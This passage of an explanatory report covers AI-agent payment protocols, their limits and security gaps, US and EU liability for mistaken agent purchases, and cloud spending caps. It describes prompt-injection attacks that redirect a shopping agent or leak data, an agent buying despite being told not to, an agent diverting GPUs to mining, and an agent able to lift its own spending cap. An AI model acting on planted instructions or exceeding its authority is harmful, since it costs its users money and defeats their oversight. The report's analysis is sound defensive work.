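"Close to the main stage" is the hardest part of the request to enforce. AP2 has no field for distance, so the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of product codes, and Lena has to catch any mistakes in it. If the seller had not yet published its codes, or could not tell whether a ticket met the limits, it could return an error and ask Lena to approve the final purchase herself, which she cannot easily do from a plane.

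### The constraint fields

Version 0.2 defines two constraints for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates:

| Constraint | What it limits | Lena's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Where the agent may buy | The official ticket seller |
| Line items | Products and quantities | Two tickets, block A or B |
| Amount range | Smallest and largest single payment, and its currency | Up to $1,000 |
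| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | The official ticket seller |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which card or account pays | One card |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | Which firms may start a payment from a bank account | Not used |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest date of payment | Friday |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and how many times | Not used |
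| Budget | Total across repeated payments | Not used |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | The one for the tickets |

Developers may define further constraints, such as a maximum distance from the stage, but a verifier must reject a mandate that contains a constraint it doesn't recognize. Sellers therefore can't ignore a new kind of limit, but a mandate that includes one won't work until they support it. Unlike robot 17's written grant, AP2 has no field for place, and it expresses purpose only as a list of products. Another agent can't use a stolen open mandate, because only the holder of the original agent's private key can close it. Version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

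Recurrence and budget suit a robot better than a concertgoer. The courier company allows robot 17 four bridge crossings a day at up to €2 each. The "daily" setting for recurrence would allow only one. The company could instead issue a mandate each morning that the robot may use on demand, up to four times, until 20:00. It could also add a budget *B*, and the verifier would then accept a payment *a* only if

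*a* + *S* ≤ *B*

where *S* is the sum of the payments already made under the mandate. With a budget of €7, the robot could make three crossings at €2 but not a fourth at full price.

As with copied tokens, the budget limits total spending only if one provider keeps the running total, so the company should also restrict the mandate to one account.

AP2's units are also inconsistent. It defines the amount range in whole cents, so Lena's $1,000 limit is written as 100000, but the example next to the definition uses 100.50. The budget takes a decimal number, such as 1000.00 in its example. A developer who enters 1000 as the amount range would limit Lena to $10, and a verifier that reads 100000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what she approved.

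### The move to the FIDO Alliance

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, will continue developing the specification. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Kaushik describes AP2 as a standard way to define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent as a standard way to prove it. A bank, a card network and a merchant could each check what the user approved without relying on the agent company's private logs.

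The transfer makes wide adoption of AP2 more likely, but there is little practical experience with it yet. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate* because they found no complete public deployment.

### Tokens with built-in limits

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent can create, update, complete or cancel a checkout, and the merchant keeps the official record of it. The agent pays with a shared payment token that contains the limits on the purchase. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists these limits as amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. For Lena's tickets, the token might allow $950 to the ticket seller, in this session only, for the next fifteen minutes. A stolen copy would therefore be of little use for any other purchase.

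Such a token has no list of acceptable products and cannot represent an instruction to buy something next Friday. Nordic APIs' *A Guide to 5 Agent Payment Protocols* describes ACP as better suited to purchases with a person present than to fully autonomous ones. OpenAI used ACP for purchases inside ChatGPT, starting with Etsy sellers, but had scaled back these purchases by March 2026.

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay both launched in 2025. In each, the card network replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent, and the user can set limits on the agent's spending. The network and the issuing bank can refuse a payment outside those limits, even if the seller checks nothing. But they mainly see the amount and the seller, so they can enforce Lena's $1,000 limit more easily than her choice of seats.

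Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to shopping sites so that sellers can tell them from hostile bots. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International, a payment company, to make their agent protocols compatible. Merchants will probably have to support several designs for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for one to become dominant.

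### ChatGPT Wallet

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Adult US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro can use it for purchases made by their ChatGPT agents, called dots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

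People who use ChatGPT Wallet save a card in it one time. Whenever an agent is ready to buy something, its user sees what is in the cart, how much it costs and which card will pay, and must then approve with a check such as Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a token only after that. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The user keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

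Lena could use the wallet for her tickets only if she could approve the purchase from the plane. In return, she would see the actual seats and price before paying, and nobody would have to translate "close to the main stage" into product codes. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, which would be close to an open mandate in AP2. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button", but points out that no rule yet settles who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit and still buys the wrong thing.

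A seller may refuse a purchase that the user has approved. United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Other sellers may block agents unintentionally. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that the tokens work with existing checkouts but a seller's fraud filter may still refuse the purchase. OpenAI asks sites to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots.

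### Paying for one request at a time

Cards are a poor fit for purchases of a cent or less, because the fixed fee on each payment can exceed the price. Agents make many such purchases, for example of data. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and that sites rarely used. Suppose robot 17 wants a traffic report that costs one cent:

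1. The robot requests the report from a traffic service.
2. The service answers with code 402, the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay.
3. The robot signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that follows the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The service, or another company that handles payments for it, verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain. The robot receives the report.

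The robot needs no account or access key at the traffic service. Jiang and colleagues cite x402's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. The number doesn't show the total amount paid, and some of the payments may have been tests.

x402 itself does not limit the robot's total spending. The limit has to come from the software that controls the wallet, or from the wallet's balance. If the company puts €10 in the wallet, the robot can lose €10. A separate signing service could also refuse payments above a cent or to unknown addresses, as long as the robot has no copy of the private key.

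The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, uses the same status code but also accepts cards. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues judged it the most operationally mature of the agent payment protocols they compared. For frequent small purchases, an agent can open a session by putting a deposit in escrow, then pay with signed vouchers that do not each have to go through the blockchain.

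If robot 17 deposits $2 and each report costs a cent, its first voucher is for $0.01, its second for a running total of $0.02, and so on. After 60 reports the service redeems the latest voucher for $0.60, and the other $1.40 goes back to the robot's wallet. The robot can't spend more than its deposit, because the service can't redeem a voucher for more than $2.

### Limits, refunds and stolen tokens

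The designs differ in who enforces the limit, whether the payer can get the money back, and how much a thief could spend:

| Design | Where someone enforces the limit | Can the payer reverse the payment? | What a thief could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card number | Issuing bank | Often, through a card dispute | Up to the card's limit, at most shops |
| AP2 | Credential provider, merchant and payment processor | Depends on the payment method | With the token, one checkout; with an open mandate alone, nothing |
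| ACP | Payment processor | Often, through a card dispute | The set amount, at one merchant, before the token expires |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | Card network and issuing bank | Often, through a card dispute | Whatever the token's limits allow |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, before each payment | Often, through a card dispute | At least the approved purchase; more if the network accepts the token elsewhere |
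| x402 | Wallet software, or the wallet's balance | No, unless the seller gives a refund | With a signed payment, that one payment; with the private key, the whole balance |
| MPP | Wallet software, or the session's deposit | By card, often; in stablecoin, only the unused deposit comes back | With a voucher, only money meant for that service; with the signing key, the rest of the deposit at that service |

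A card dispute usually starts with the issuing bank, which can take the money back from the merchant. A blockchain has no such bank, so a mistaken stablecoin payment is normally final. Putting AP2 in front of x402, as one of Google's samples does, improves the evidence of what the user authorized but doesn't make the payment reversible.

Escrow can partly replace a dispute process. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol from the company Virtuals, which is unrelated to the other protocol abbreviated ACP. It holds the payment and the goods until a third agent has judged whether the seller delivered what it promised. This helps when goods never arrive, but an attacker can target the agent that judges the delivery. According to an Ethereum proposal based on this protocol, agents on Virtuals' platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification, but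 nobody has audited that figure.

### Replay and payments for the wrong thing

A replay reuses a valid authorization, and it can happen without an attack. For example, Robot 17 may pay for a traffic report, lose its connection before the response arrives and pay again. ACP and MPP use idempotency to prevent this, meaning the server recognizes a repeated request and charges for it only once. In x402's usual form, each signed payment contains a random number that the stablecoin's program accepts only once. This blocks a second copy of the same payment, but not a new payment that the robot signs because it treats the first as failed.

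Aviv and colleagues report that an earlier study by Lan and colleagues found flaws in version 0.1 of AP2 that let someone reuse a mandate or attach it to a different purchase without detection. Version 0.2 uses the hash to tie each closed mandate to one checkout. For open mandates, it forbids the agent to sign a second purchase until a signed receipt shows the first one failed.

That rule places a duty on the agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If an attacker took control of Lena's agent and signed for two pairs of tickets at $950 a pair, she could lose $1,900 on a $1,000 mandate unless one of these companies noticed. AP2's designers suggest keeping the agent's signing key in deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. The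 credential provider could also count how often it sees the same open mandate, as it already must when a mandate contains a budget.

Attaching a valid payment to the wrong purchase resembles the charging attack in which the van's signature didn't specify a station. In x402's usual form, the signature covers the payer, the payee, the amount, a time window and the one-time number, but not what the payer is buying. If the traffic service sells two different reports at one cent each, the signature alone doesn't show which one robot 17 paid for. MPP can bind the payment to the specific request. AP2 does something similar by including in Lena's payment mandate the hash of a document that lists her seats.

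Jiang and colleagues looked for such gaps in x402, MPP, ACP and AP2 with Tamarin, a program that examines every possible order of messages in a mathematical model of a protocol. They assumed an attacker who can intercept, change and repeat messages, and an agent that may misuse any permission it has. Many of the properties they tested have this form:

Effect(*γ*) at time *i* ⟹ Requirements(*γ*) at some time *j* < *i*

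Here *γ* is the context of a transaction, such as the parties, the price and the product. For example, if the effect is that the service delivers report *r*, the requirement may be that someone has already paid for *r*, not for another report. Tamarin either proves that the property always holds in the model or produces a sequence of messages that violates it.

Of the 86 cases the team tested, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 revealed undocumented inconsistencies. In many of the failures, each step was valid by itself, but together the steps did not match what the user had authorized. For each violation, the team added the missing rule to its model and confirmed that the violated property then held.

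These faults are in the rules, so a careful company may already have fixed some of them in its own software. The team checked the new x402 findings against three existing implementations and validated ten representative findings across the protocols, using working demonstrations, the protocols' own code and data formats, or step-by-step traces. While the developers worked on fixes, the team withheld details that would help attackers, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious each fault is.

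### Manipulated agents

An attacker who can influence the agent before anyone signs does not need to forge or replay anything. Aviv and colleagues describe a study by Debi and colleagues of version 0.1. In that study, text planted in an AP2-style shopping agent changed how it ranked products and made it leak user data, while the mandates' signatures remained valid throughout.

A threat analysis of version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lists 48 threats, including eight rated as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. The risk depends partly on choices that AP2 leaves to developers, such as whether several agents share the same tools. The researchers demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight high-risk threats. They ran the attacks on their own test system, so the results show that the attacks are feasible but not how often they would succeed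 against a real company.

Suppose a web page causes Lena's agent to mistake a lookalike site for the official ticket seller while it is drafting her mandates. The trusted surface accurately displays the false name, and Lena, who is about to board, approves it. On Friday the agent buys two "block B" tickets for $950, and every later check succeeds because the purchase matches what she signed. The mandate limits her loss to $1,000 and preserves evidence for a dispute, but it does not prevent the fraud.

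The designs defend against these attacks in different ways:

| Design | Replay | Payment for the wrong thing | Manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | One checkout per closed mandate; the agent waits for a rejection before trying again | The same hash in both closed mandates | The user's constraints, which deterministic code checks |
| ACP | Single-use token; idempotency | Token names the merchant and the checkout session | Maximum amount; a user who is normally present |
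| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A one-time code for each payment | Token belongs to one agent; Visa's signed requests name the site | Limits at the network or bank |
| ChatGPT Wallet | A new approval for every purchase | The user sees the items and the total | The same approval |
| x402 | One-time number | Signature names the payee and the amount, but not the product | Wallet software, or the balance |
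| MPP | Expiry; idempotency | Payment linked to the request | Wallet software, or the deposit |

Asking the user to approve each purchase is the most direct protection against a manipulated agent, but it works only if the user reads each request. Someone who approves thirty purchases a day probably won't notice a misspelled seller name, though someone who approves one a week may.

The courier company has an easier task than Lena, because it knows the bridge operator and the charging firms in advance. It can write the list of payees from its own contracts, so that no web page robot 17 reads can add a name.

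## Purchases within the limit but against the instructions

An agent can obey every limit in its mandate and still buy something its user doesn't want. Wagman imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a vacation for at most $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes checked bags from the fare. The family authorized every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the family didn't get the trip it asked for.

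A bank can enforce the $5,000 limit by comparing each payment with the money left. But checking whether a payment serves the intended purpose, a beach vacation on a particular weekend, requires knowing what the agent bought and what the family wanted.

An agent can spend less than expected and still make a purchase it wasn't authorized to make. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If its agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller, the agent saves money but exceeds its permission. Robot 17 would make a similar mistake if it paid the €1.20 toll, which is under its €2 limit, to reach an address that isn't on its delivery list.

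### What a signed mandate can prove

Wagman's criticism of signed mandates, such as those in AP2, comes down to four steps:

1. A valid signature proves what the user approved.
2. Other companies can enforce that approval only where it consists of fields a program can check, such as a price, a seller or a date.
3. Much of what people want from a purchase is not in those fields.
4. A valid mandate therefore cannot show that the agent served its user.

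A signature proves little if it doesn't cover the task at hand. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway, using a general access token the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid token, but the instruction not to buy stays with the company that provides the agent. The article proposes that this company turn each request into limits that other systems can enforce, which in this case are 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The user approves these limits before the agent starts, so they can catch a misreading.

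More detailed mandates would weaken the argument considerably. Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user accepts, and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A program could also check the travel dates, the number of bags and the distance to the beach. So all three faults in the family's trip could be the result of a mandate with too few fields. But the sellers would have to support the extra fields, and the family would have to think of them in advance.

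Users don't think of every requirement when they write a mandate. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching all of the user's specifications, with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. A traveller who has missed such a flight can add a minimum connection time to the next mandate, but some other omission will cause trouble later. Wishes such as "somewhere relaxing" are even harder to express as a field in a mandate.

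A detailed mandate can prove that an agent failed, for example when a flight's date contradicts the date field, but it cannot prove that the agent chose well. If two hotels meet every condition and the agent picks the worse one because the agent's provider earns a commission on it, the booking still satisfies the mandate.

### When the agent should ask

Users can set a rule for when an agent should ask without predicting what will go wrong. Goodwin suggests a pause before purchases from unusual merchants, for atypical amounts or through new payment methods. Wagman's condition about nonrefundable purchases is especially useful because it covers any mistake that would be expensive to undo. An agent that had confused the weekends would still have had to stop before paying for the flights.

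| Fault in the trip | Richer mandate | Rule for when to ask | Approval of each purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights on the wrong weekend | Prevents it if the family gave the dates | The agent asks, because the flights are nonrefundable | The family can see the dates |
| Hotel 40 minutes from the beach | Prevents it if the family set a distance | The agent probably doesn't ask, but the family can cancel a refundable room | Helps only if the screen shows the distance |
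| No checked bags | Prevents it if the family listed the bags | The agent asks if a changed offer is one of the triggers | Helps only if the screen shows the change |

Wagman argues that ChatGPT Wallet's requirement that users approve each purchase will not and should not last, and that users will instead approve the instructions they give an agent. A user who has to judge every purchase has delegated only the search, and delegating the decision is a large part of what makes an agent useful. The argument is hard to dispute for small, frequent purchases, since no one at the courier company will approve each one-cent traffic report that robot 17 buys.

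Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, argues for keeping human approval because a person can stop a mistake that no rule anticipated. Even if an agent goes rogue, he tells Umoh in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, "you can say no". Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025) describes a process in which the agent displays options and the customer picks one before the agent obtains the payment details. Even for ordinary outgoing payments, PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming call.

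Both sides are right about different purchases. Roughly, an agent should ask if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the purchase is wrong, *d* is the chance that the user would notice, *L* is the money the user could not get back, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose *p* is 2% and *d* is 50%. For $1,800 of nonrefundable flights, asking saves $18 on average, which is worth a minute of most people's time. For a one-cent report it saves a hundredth of a cent. Frequent requests also make *d* smaller, so asking about every trivial purchase weakens the check on the expensive ones.

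By this measure, Wagman's example is a poor argument for ending approval. The trip involves only a few bookings and up to $5,000, so the family would lose little by confirming each one. But if they tap "approve" on a screen that shows the wrong weekend, they can hardly claim afterwards that the agent acted without permission.

### Who pays under US law

In the United States, whether such a purchase counts as unauthorized depends on how the agent paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. In Lexaris's copy of the rule, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given an "access device", such as a card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no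 longer allowed to make transfers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the rule and publishes an official interpretation of it. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is "fully liable" for transfers that exceed the authority given.

A consumer may lose much more money when an agent disobeys instructions than when a thief steals a debit card. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss pays at most $50, even if the thief spent $800. The same consumer may lose the full $800 if their own agent spends it on the wrong flights.

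Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which uses a broader test. A charge counts as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. It has apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Suppose the family gives its agent a credit card but forbids nonrefundable fares. The agent has no actual authority to buy one, but it may have apparent authority, because the airline has seen only a valid card and doesn't know about the ban.

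Courts have broadly interpreted a cardholder's permission for someone else to use an account. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder was paid $25 a month to let someone else use the account. The cardholder could not claim unauthorized use, even though a third person may have made the charges.

Credit card users can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people who merely dislike an agent's choice to describe it as a failure of delivery, and says that the merchant bears the loss in practice. If the family described the purchases honestly, their claim would be weak, because the airline and the hotel delivered what the agent ordered.

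Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, a company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorized it. A US courier company whose robot sent a wire transfer for the wrong server could rarely recover the money from its bank.

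Card networks can cover more than the law requires, and American Express has announced plans to cover errors by AI agents. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that a customer who asked for green shoes and got nonrefundable red ones would not have to pay for them. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets narrower terms. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the instruction the customer approved, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. The company may also reject claims based on subjective wishes such as "best" or "really nice".

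The family could therefore expect a refund of a booking for the wrong weekend if the approved instruction included the dates, but probably not of one for a hotel that was not "close to the beach". The cover would be limited to roughly the same conditions that a mandate can record in checkable fields.

### Consent in EU payment law

Under the EU's current Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider, and that consent can cover a series of payments. If the family's bank accepts signed mandates as a form of consent, flights within the mandate are probably authorized, even if they are for the wrong weekend. If the agent instead finds a one-time code in the family's email and enters it without permission, the family has a better claim, though the bank might argue that the family was grossly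 negligent in giving the agent access to the codes.

The directive's other safeguards also deal mainly with the amount paid. For online payments, it generally requires authentication tied to a specific amount and payee, but not to a product. A payer can also reclaim a payment initiated through the seller if the approval did not state the exact amount and the sum was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. Neither rule helps if the system books the wrong flight from the right airline at a normal price. Consumer law helps in some cases, since EU shoppers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, but that right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates.

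A new regulation would replace much of the directive. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its text on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to vote, so the regulation is not yet law.

### What no court or regulator has settled

US lawyers disagree about how much of this is unsettled. Goodwin considers disputes between a user and a bank largely settled, because users generally must pay for whatever another person or an AI agent does with credentials they supplied. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues write in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that it is unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account satisfies Regulation E's authorization requirements. The Consumer Bankers Association also asks whether a user who connects an agent has provided an access device.

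Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, which excludes software. The consumer may still be liable either way. If the company behind the agent made the transfer, the consumer gave that company access and is liable for what it does. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit found when Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon, the consumer made the transfer. Goodwin's prediction that the user pays therefore seems the safer one, although no court has confirmed it for a payment by an AI agent.

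The CFPB's interpretation protects consumers when someone obtains their access device through fraud. It is harder to apply to a hijacked agent, because an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page causes the agent to use the card or code without ever obtaining it.

Two other parts of Regulation E might help consumers. Banks must correct "errors", which, as Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out, include an "incorrect" transfer. That word fits a payment of the wrong sum better than a correct payment for the wrong flight. Under the CFPB's guidance, a company also counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A company that offers a wallet for agents might fit this description, and would then have some of a bank's duties to its users.

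Disputes between users and agent providers are the least settled. Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Courts have not yet tested signed mandates as evidence, according to Klungness and colleagues. It is also unclear whether software counts as a legal agent. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that if it doesn't, it may owe its user no duty of loyalty or care. Someone who builds their own agent may have no provider to sue. For a customer with a small claim, the terms of service may require arbitration and rule out a class action.

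### Three ways to allocate the loss

Wagman wants the parties to settle in advance who pays, and suggests assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The agent's provider would pay if the family stated its dates and the agent misread them, while the family would pay if it never mentioned the beach. This gives each party a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost. But someone has to investigate each case, which makes little sense for a $60 baggage fee, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

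A simpler rule would follow the example of chip cards. When card networks introduced chips, they made whichever party had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. For agents, the loss could fall on a provider that did not pass on the user's approved instruction, or on a seller that did not check it. Such a rule would be easy to apply because it depends only on whether a company used the required system, but it would not determine who bears the loss when everyone used the system and the agent still chose badly. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a related idea, in which only certified agents could use the payment networks. Goodwin reports that Visa already requires agent providers to register, verify users' instructions, enforce the limits and keep records.

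A duty of loyalty addresses the agent's motives. Under US agency law, a real estate agent who works for a buyer but takes money from someone else must disclose this and usually needs the buyer's consent. Wagman proposes similar standards for agent providers, which may one day earn money from merchants through fees, paid placement or advertising. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper mentions a stricter option, a ban on kickbacks like the one for mortgage-related services. The CFPB has asked whether representatives who access consumers' financial data should owe those consumers a fiduciary duty, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, but an answer would not determine who pays for a mistaken purchase.

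| Proposal | Flights on the wrong weekend | Hotel 40 minutes from the beach | No checked bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party best able to prevent the loss | Agent provider, if the family gave the dates | Agent provider if the family asked for a hotel near the beach; otherwise the family | Airline if it hid the change; otherwise the agent provider |
| Shift like that for chip cards | Any company that failed to pass on or check the dates | Unchanged, unless the mandate set a distance | Airline, if it failed to check the mandate's list of bags |
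| Duty of loyalty | Unchanged if it was an honest mistake | Agent provider, if a commission influenced the choice | Agent provider, if it gained from the airline's offer |

The proposals work better together than as alternatives. A liability shift like the one for chip cards could settle the many cases where a company ignored a clear field in the mandate, leaving the expensive inquiry into prevention for larger losses. A duty of loyalty would cover choices that satisfy every field but benefit the provider, though it would need evidence of how the agent ranked its options, which a mandate does not contain. Fortune's article describes a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would generally require certain user agents to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the seller's and the payment company's data.

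Wagman doubts that the industry will allocate losses fairly on its own, because each company would prefer the loss to fall on another. Card payments give some reason for optimism. The card networks voluntarily adopted zero-liability policies that go beyond federal law, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes, because they wanted people to use their cards. They also charge merchants fees that help pay for this protection. Stablecoin payments have no comparable arrangement. FBT Gibbons notes that many issuers can freeze or reverse a transfer, but most do so only at the request of a government or the police.

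Unlike the family, the courier company may be able to negotiate a contract with the firm that supplies robot 17's software instead of waiting for a general rule. The contract could make the supplier pay for any purchase that breaks a written field of the grant, and leave the courier company to pay for purchases that break only the instructions it forgot to write down.

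## Cloud and model spending limits

Robot 17 can look up the price of a bridge crossing before it pays, but cloud providers and AI companies mostly measure what a customer uses and work out the charge afterwards. AI companies usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Nobody knows exactly what a request will cost when an agent sends it, so a limit such as "€2 a day" works only if someone keeps comparing it with the running total.

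### Five controls with similar names

Providers use the word "limit" for several different controls. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for most of them, because the remedies differ. A customer who has run out of prepaid credit must buy more, while one who has reached a limit they set themselves can raise it.

| Control | Who chooses the amount | What happens there | What it leaves open |
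|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The customer | The provider sends a message | All further spending |
| Quota | The provider | The provider refuses requests until the next period or until it raises the quota | Anything below a figure that may far exceed the customer's budget |
| Rate limit | Usually the provider | The provider refuses requests for a short time | The total over a day or a month |
| Prepaid balance | The customer, by paying in | The provider stops when the credit is gone | Automatic top-ups and late charges |
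| Hard cap | The customer | The provider or a gateway refuses the next charge | Charges already under way |

A spending quota mainly protects the provider. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly quotas of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can move up as they use the service. A company that treats its quota as its budget could therefore have its limit rise from $1,000 to $200,000 without deciding to raise it.

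Even a provider's lowest rate limits can allow substantial spending. Under Anthropic's lowest standard limits, a customer can send 500,000 input tokens a minute to its Claude Fable 5.2 model and receive 100,000 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $5 a minute, or $300 an hour, and use up a $500 quota in 100 minutes. Spending could be even higher, because repeated input that the provider has cached costs money but doesn't count toward the rate limit.

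A prepaid balance resembles a hard cap if automatic top-ups are off. Even then, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *How to set organization usage limits?* claimed that a balance can go "into the negative for hours before shutoff".

None of these controls limits how an agent uses resources that are already paid for, such as the GPUs that ROME diverted to mining. They also don't limit what an agent can reach with the access key that comes with a rented server.

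### What the providers offer

Providers do not always keep hard caps in place. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for individual projects in May 2024, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, wrote that he could finally publish a demo without risking "accidental bankruptcy" if it became popular. Users in another forum thread, *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, later complained that OpenAI had turned a cap into an alert without telling them. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, dates the return of OpenAI's hard limits to July 22, 2026, and counts five new or restored controls from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google in about ten weeks that summer. Because providers change these controls, a principal who depends on a cap should test it from time to time.

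According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, customers currently set a monthly amount for the organization or a project and must switch on enforcement separately. Otherwise, the amount only triggers a notification. Anthropic's customers can set limits below their quota for the whole organization or a workspace, and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a similar monthly limit. Only Anthropic's organization limit covers all of a customer's usage there. The company warns that a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of its managed agents.

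The large clouds offer less, because they sell many services that cost money simply by existing. The following table compares the main controls.

| Provider | What can stop spending | How late the cost data are |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Budget actions that block new resources or target chosen servers and databases | Updates typically 8 to 12 hours apart |
| Google Cloud | Monthly caps, each for one of four services in one project | Estimates arrive sooner; actual costs usually take up to a day, sometimes longer |
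| Microsoft Azure | A spending limit on subscriptions with a fixed credit, such as free trials | Typically 8 to 24 hours |
| OpenAI | Monthly hard limits for an organization or project | Short, but enough for a slight overrun |
| Anthropic | Monthly limits for an organization or workspace, besides the quota | Not stated |

Azure's spending limit has long been unavailable to pay-as-you-go customers, whose budgets send alerts without stopping anything. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, AWS customers can set a budget to block new purchases, either automatically or after a person approves. This does not shut down servers that are already running.

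Google's caps come closest to a real cutoff. Google Cloud (2026) released them as a preview on July 27. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists the four services they cover, which include its Gemini models and Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. When a project reaches the cap for a service, Google refuses new requests to it but finishes those already in progress and charges for them. Permanent servers and storage keep running and costing money. The cap would stop a runaway model bill but not the charges for a rented server that robot 17 left running.

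Anyone with the right permission can lift a Google spending cap, which then doesn't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. Moving the project to another billing account also removes the cap. An agent whose credential allows either action can remove its own limit, so the principal should withhold both permissions.

An agent can also misread why a request was refused. Anthropic uses the same general error type for an exhausted quota as for a rate limit, but waiting a few seconds resolves only the rate limit. An agent that retries every such error may keep retrying until the quota resets on the first of the next month.

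Each cap covers only one provider's charges, so if the courier company sets a $100 cap at each of three providers, its agents can spend $300 in total. Baker makes the same point about companies that want to know how much one employee spends across several AI services.

### How late data defeat an alert

AWS warns in its documentation that charges may pass the threshold before it can notify the customer. The size of the problem depends on how fast the agent spends. If *B* is the budget, *r* the rate of spending and *d* the delay in the cost data, the customer has already spent

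*B* + *r* × *d*

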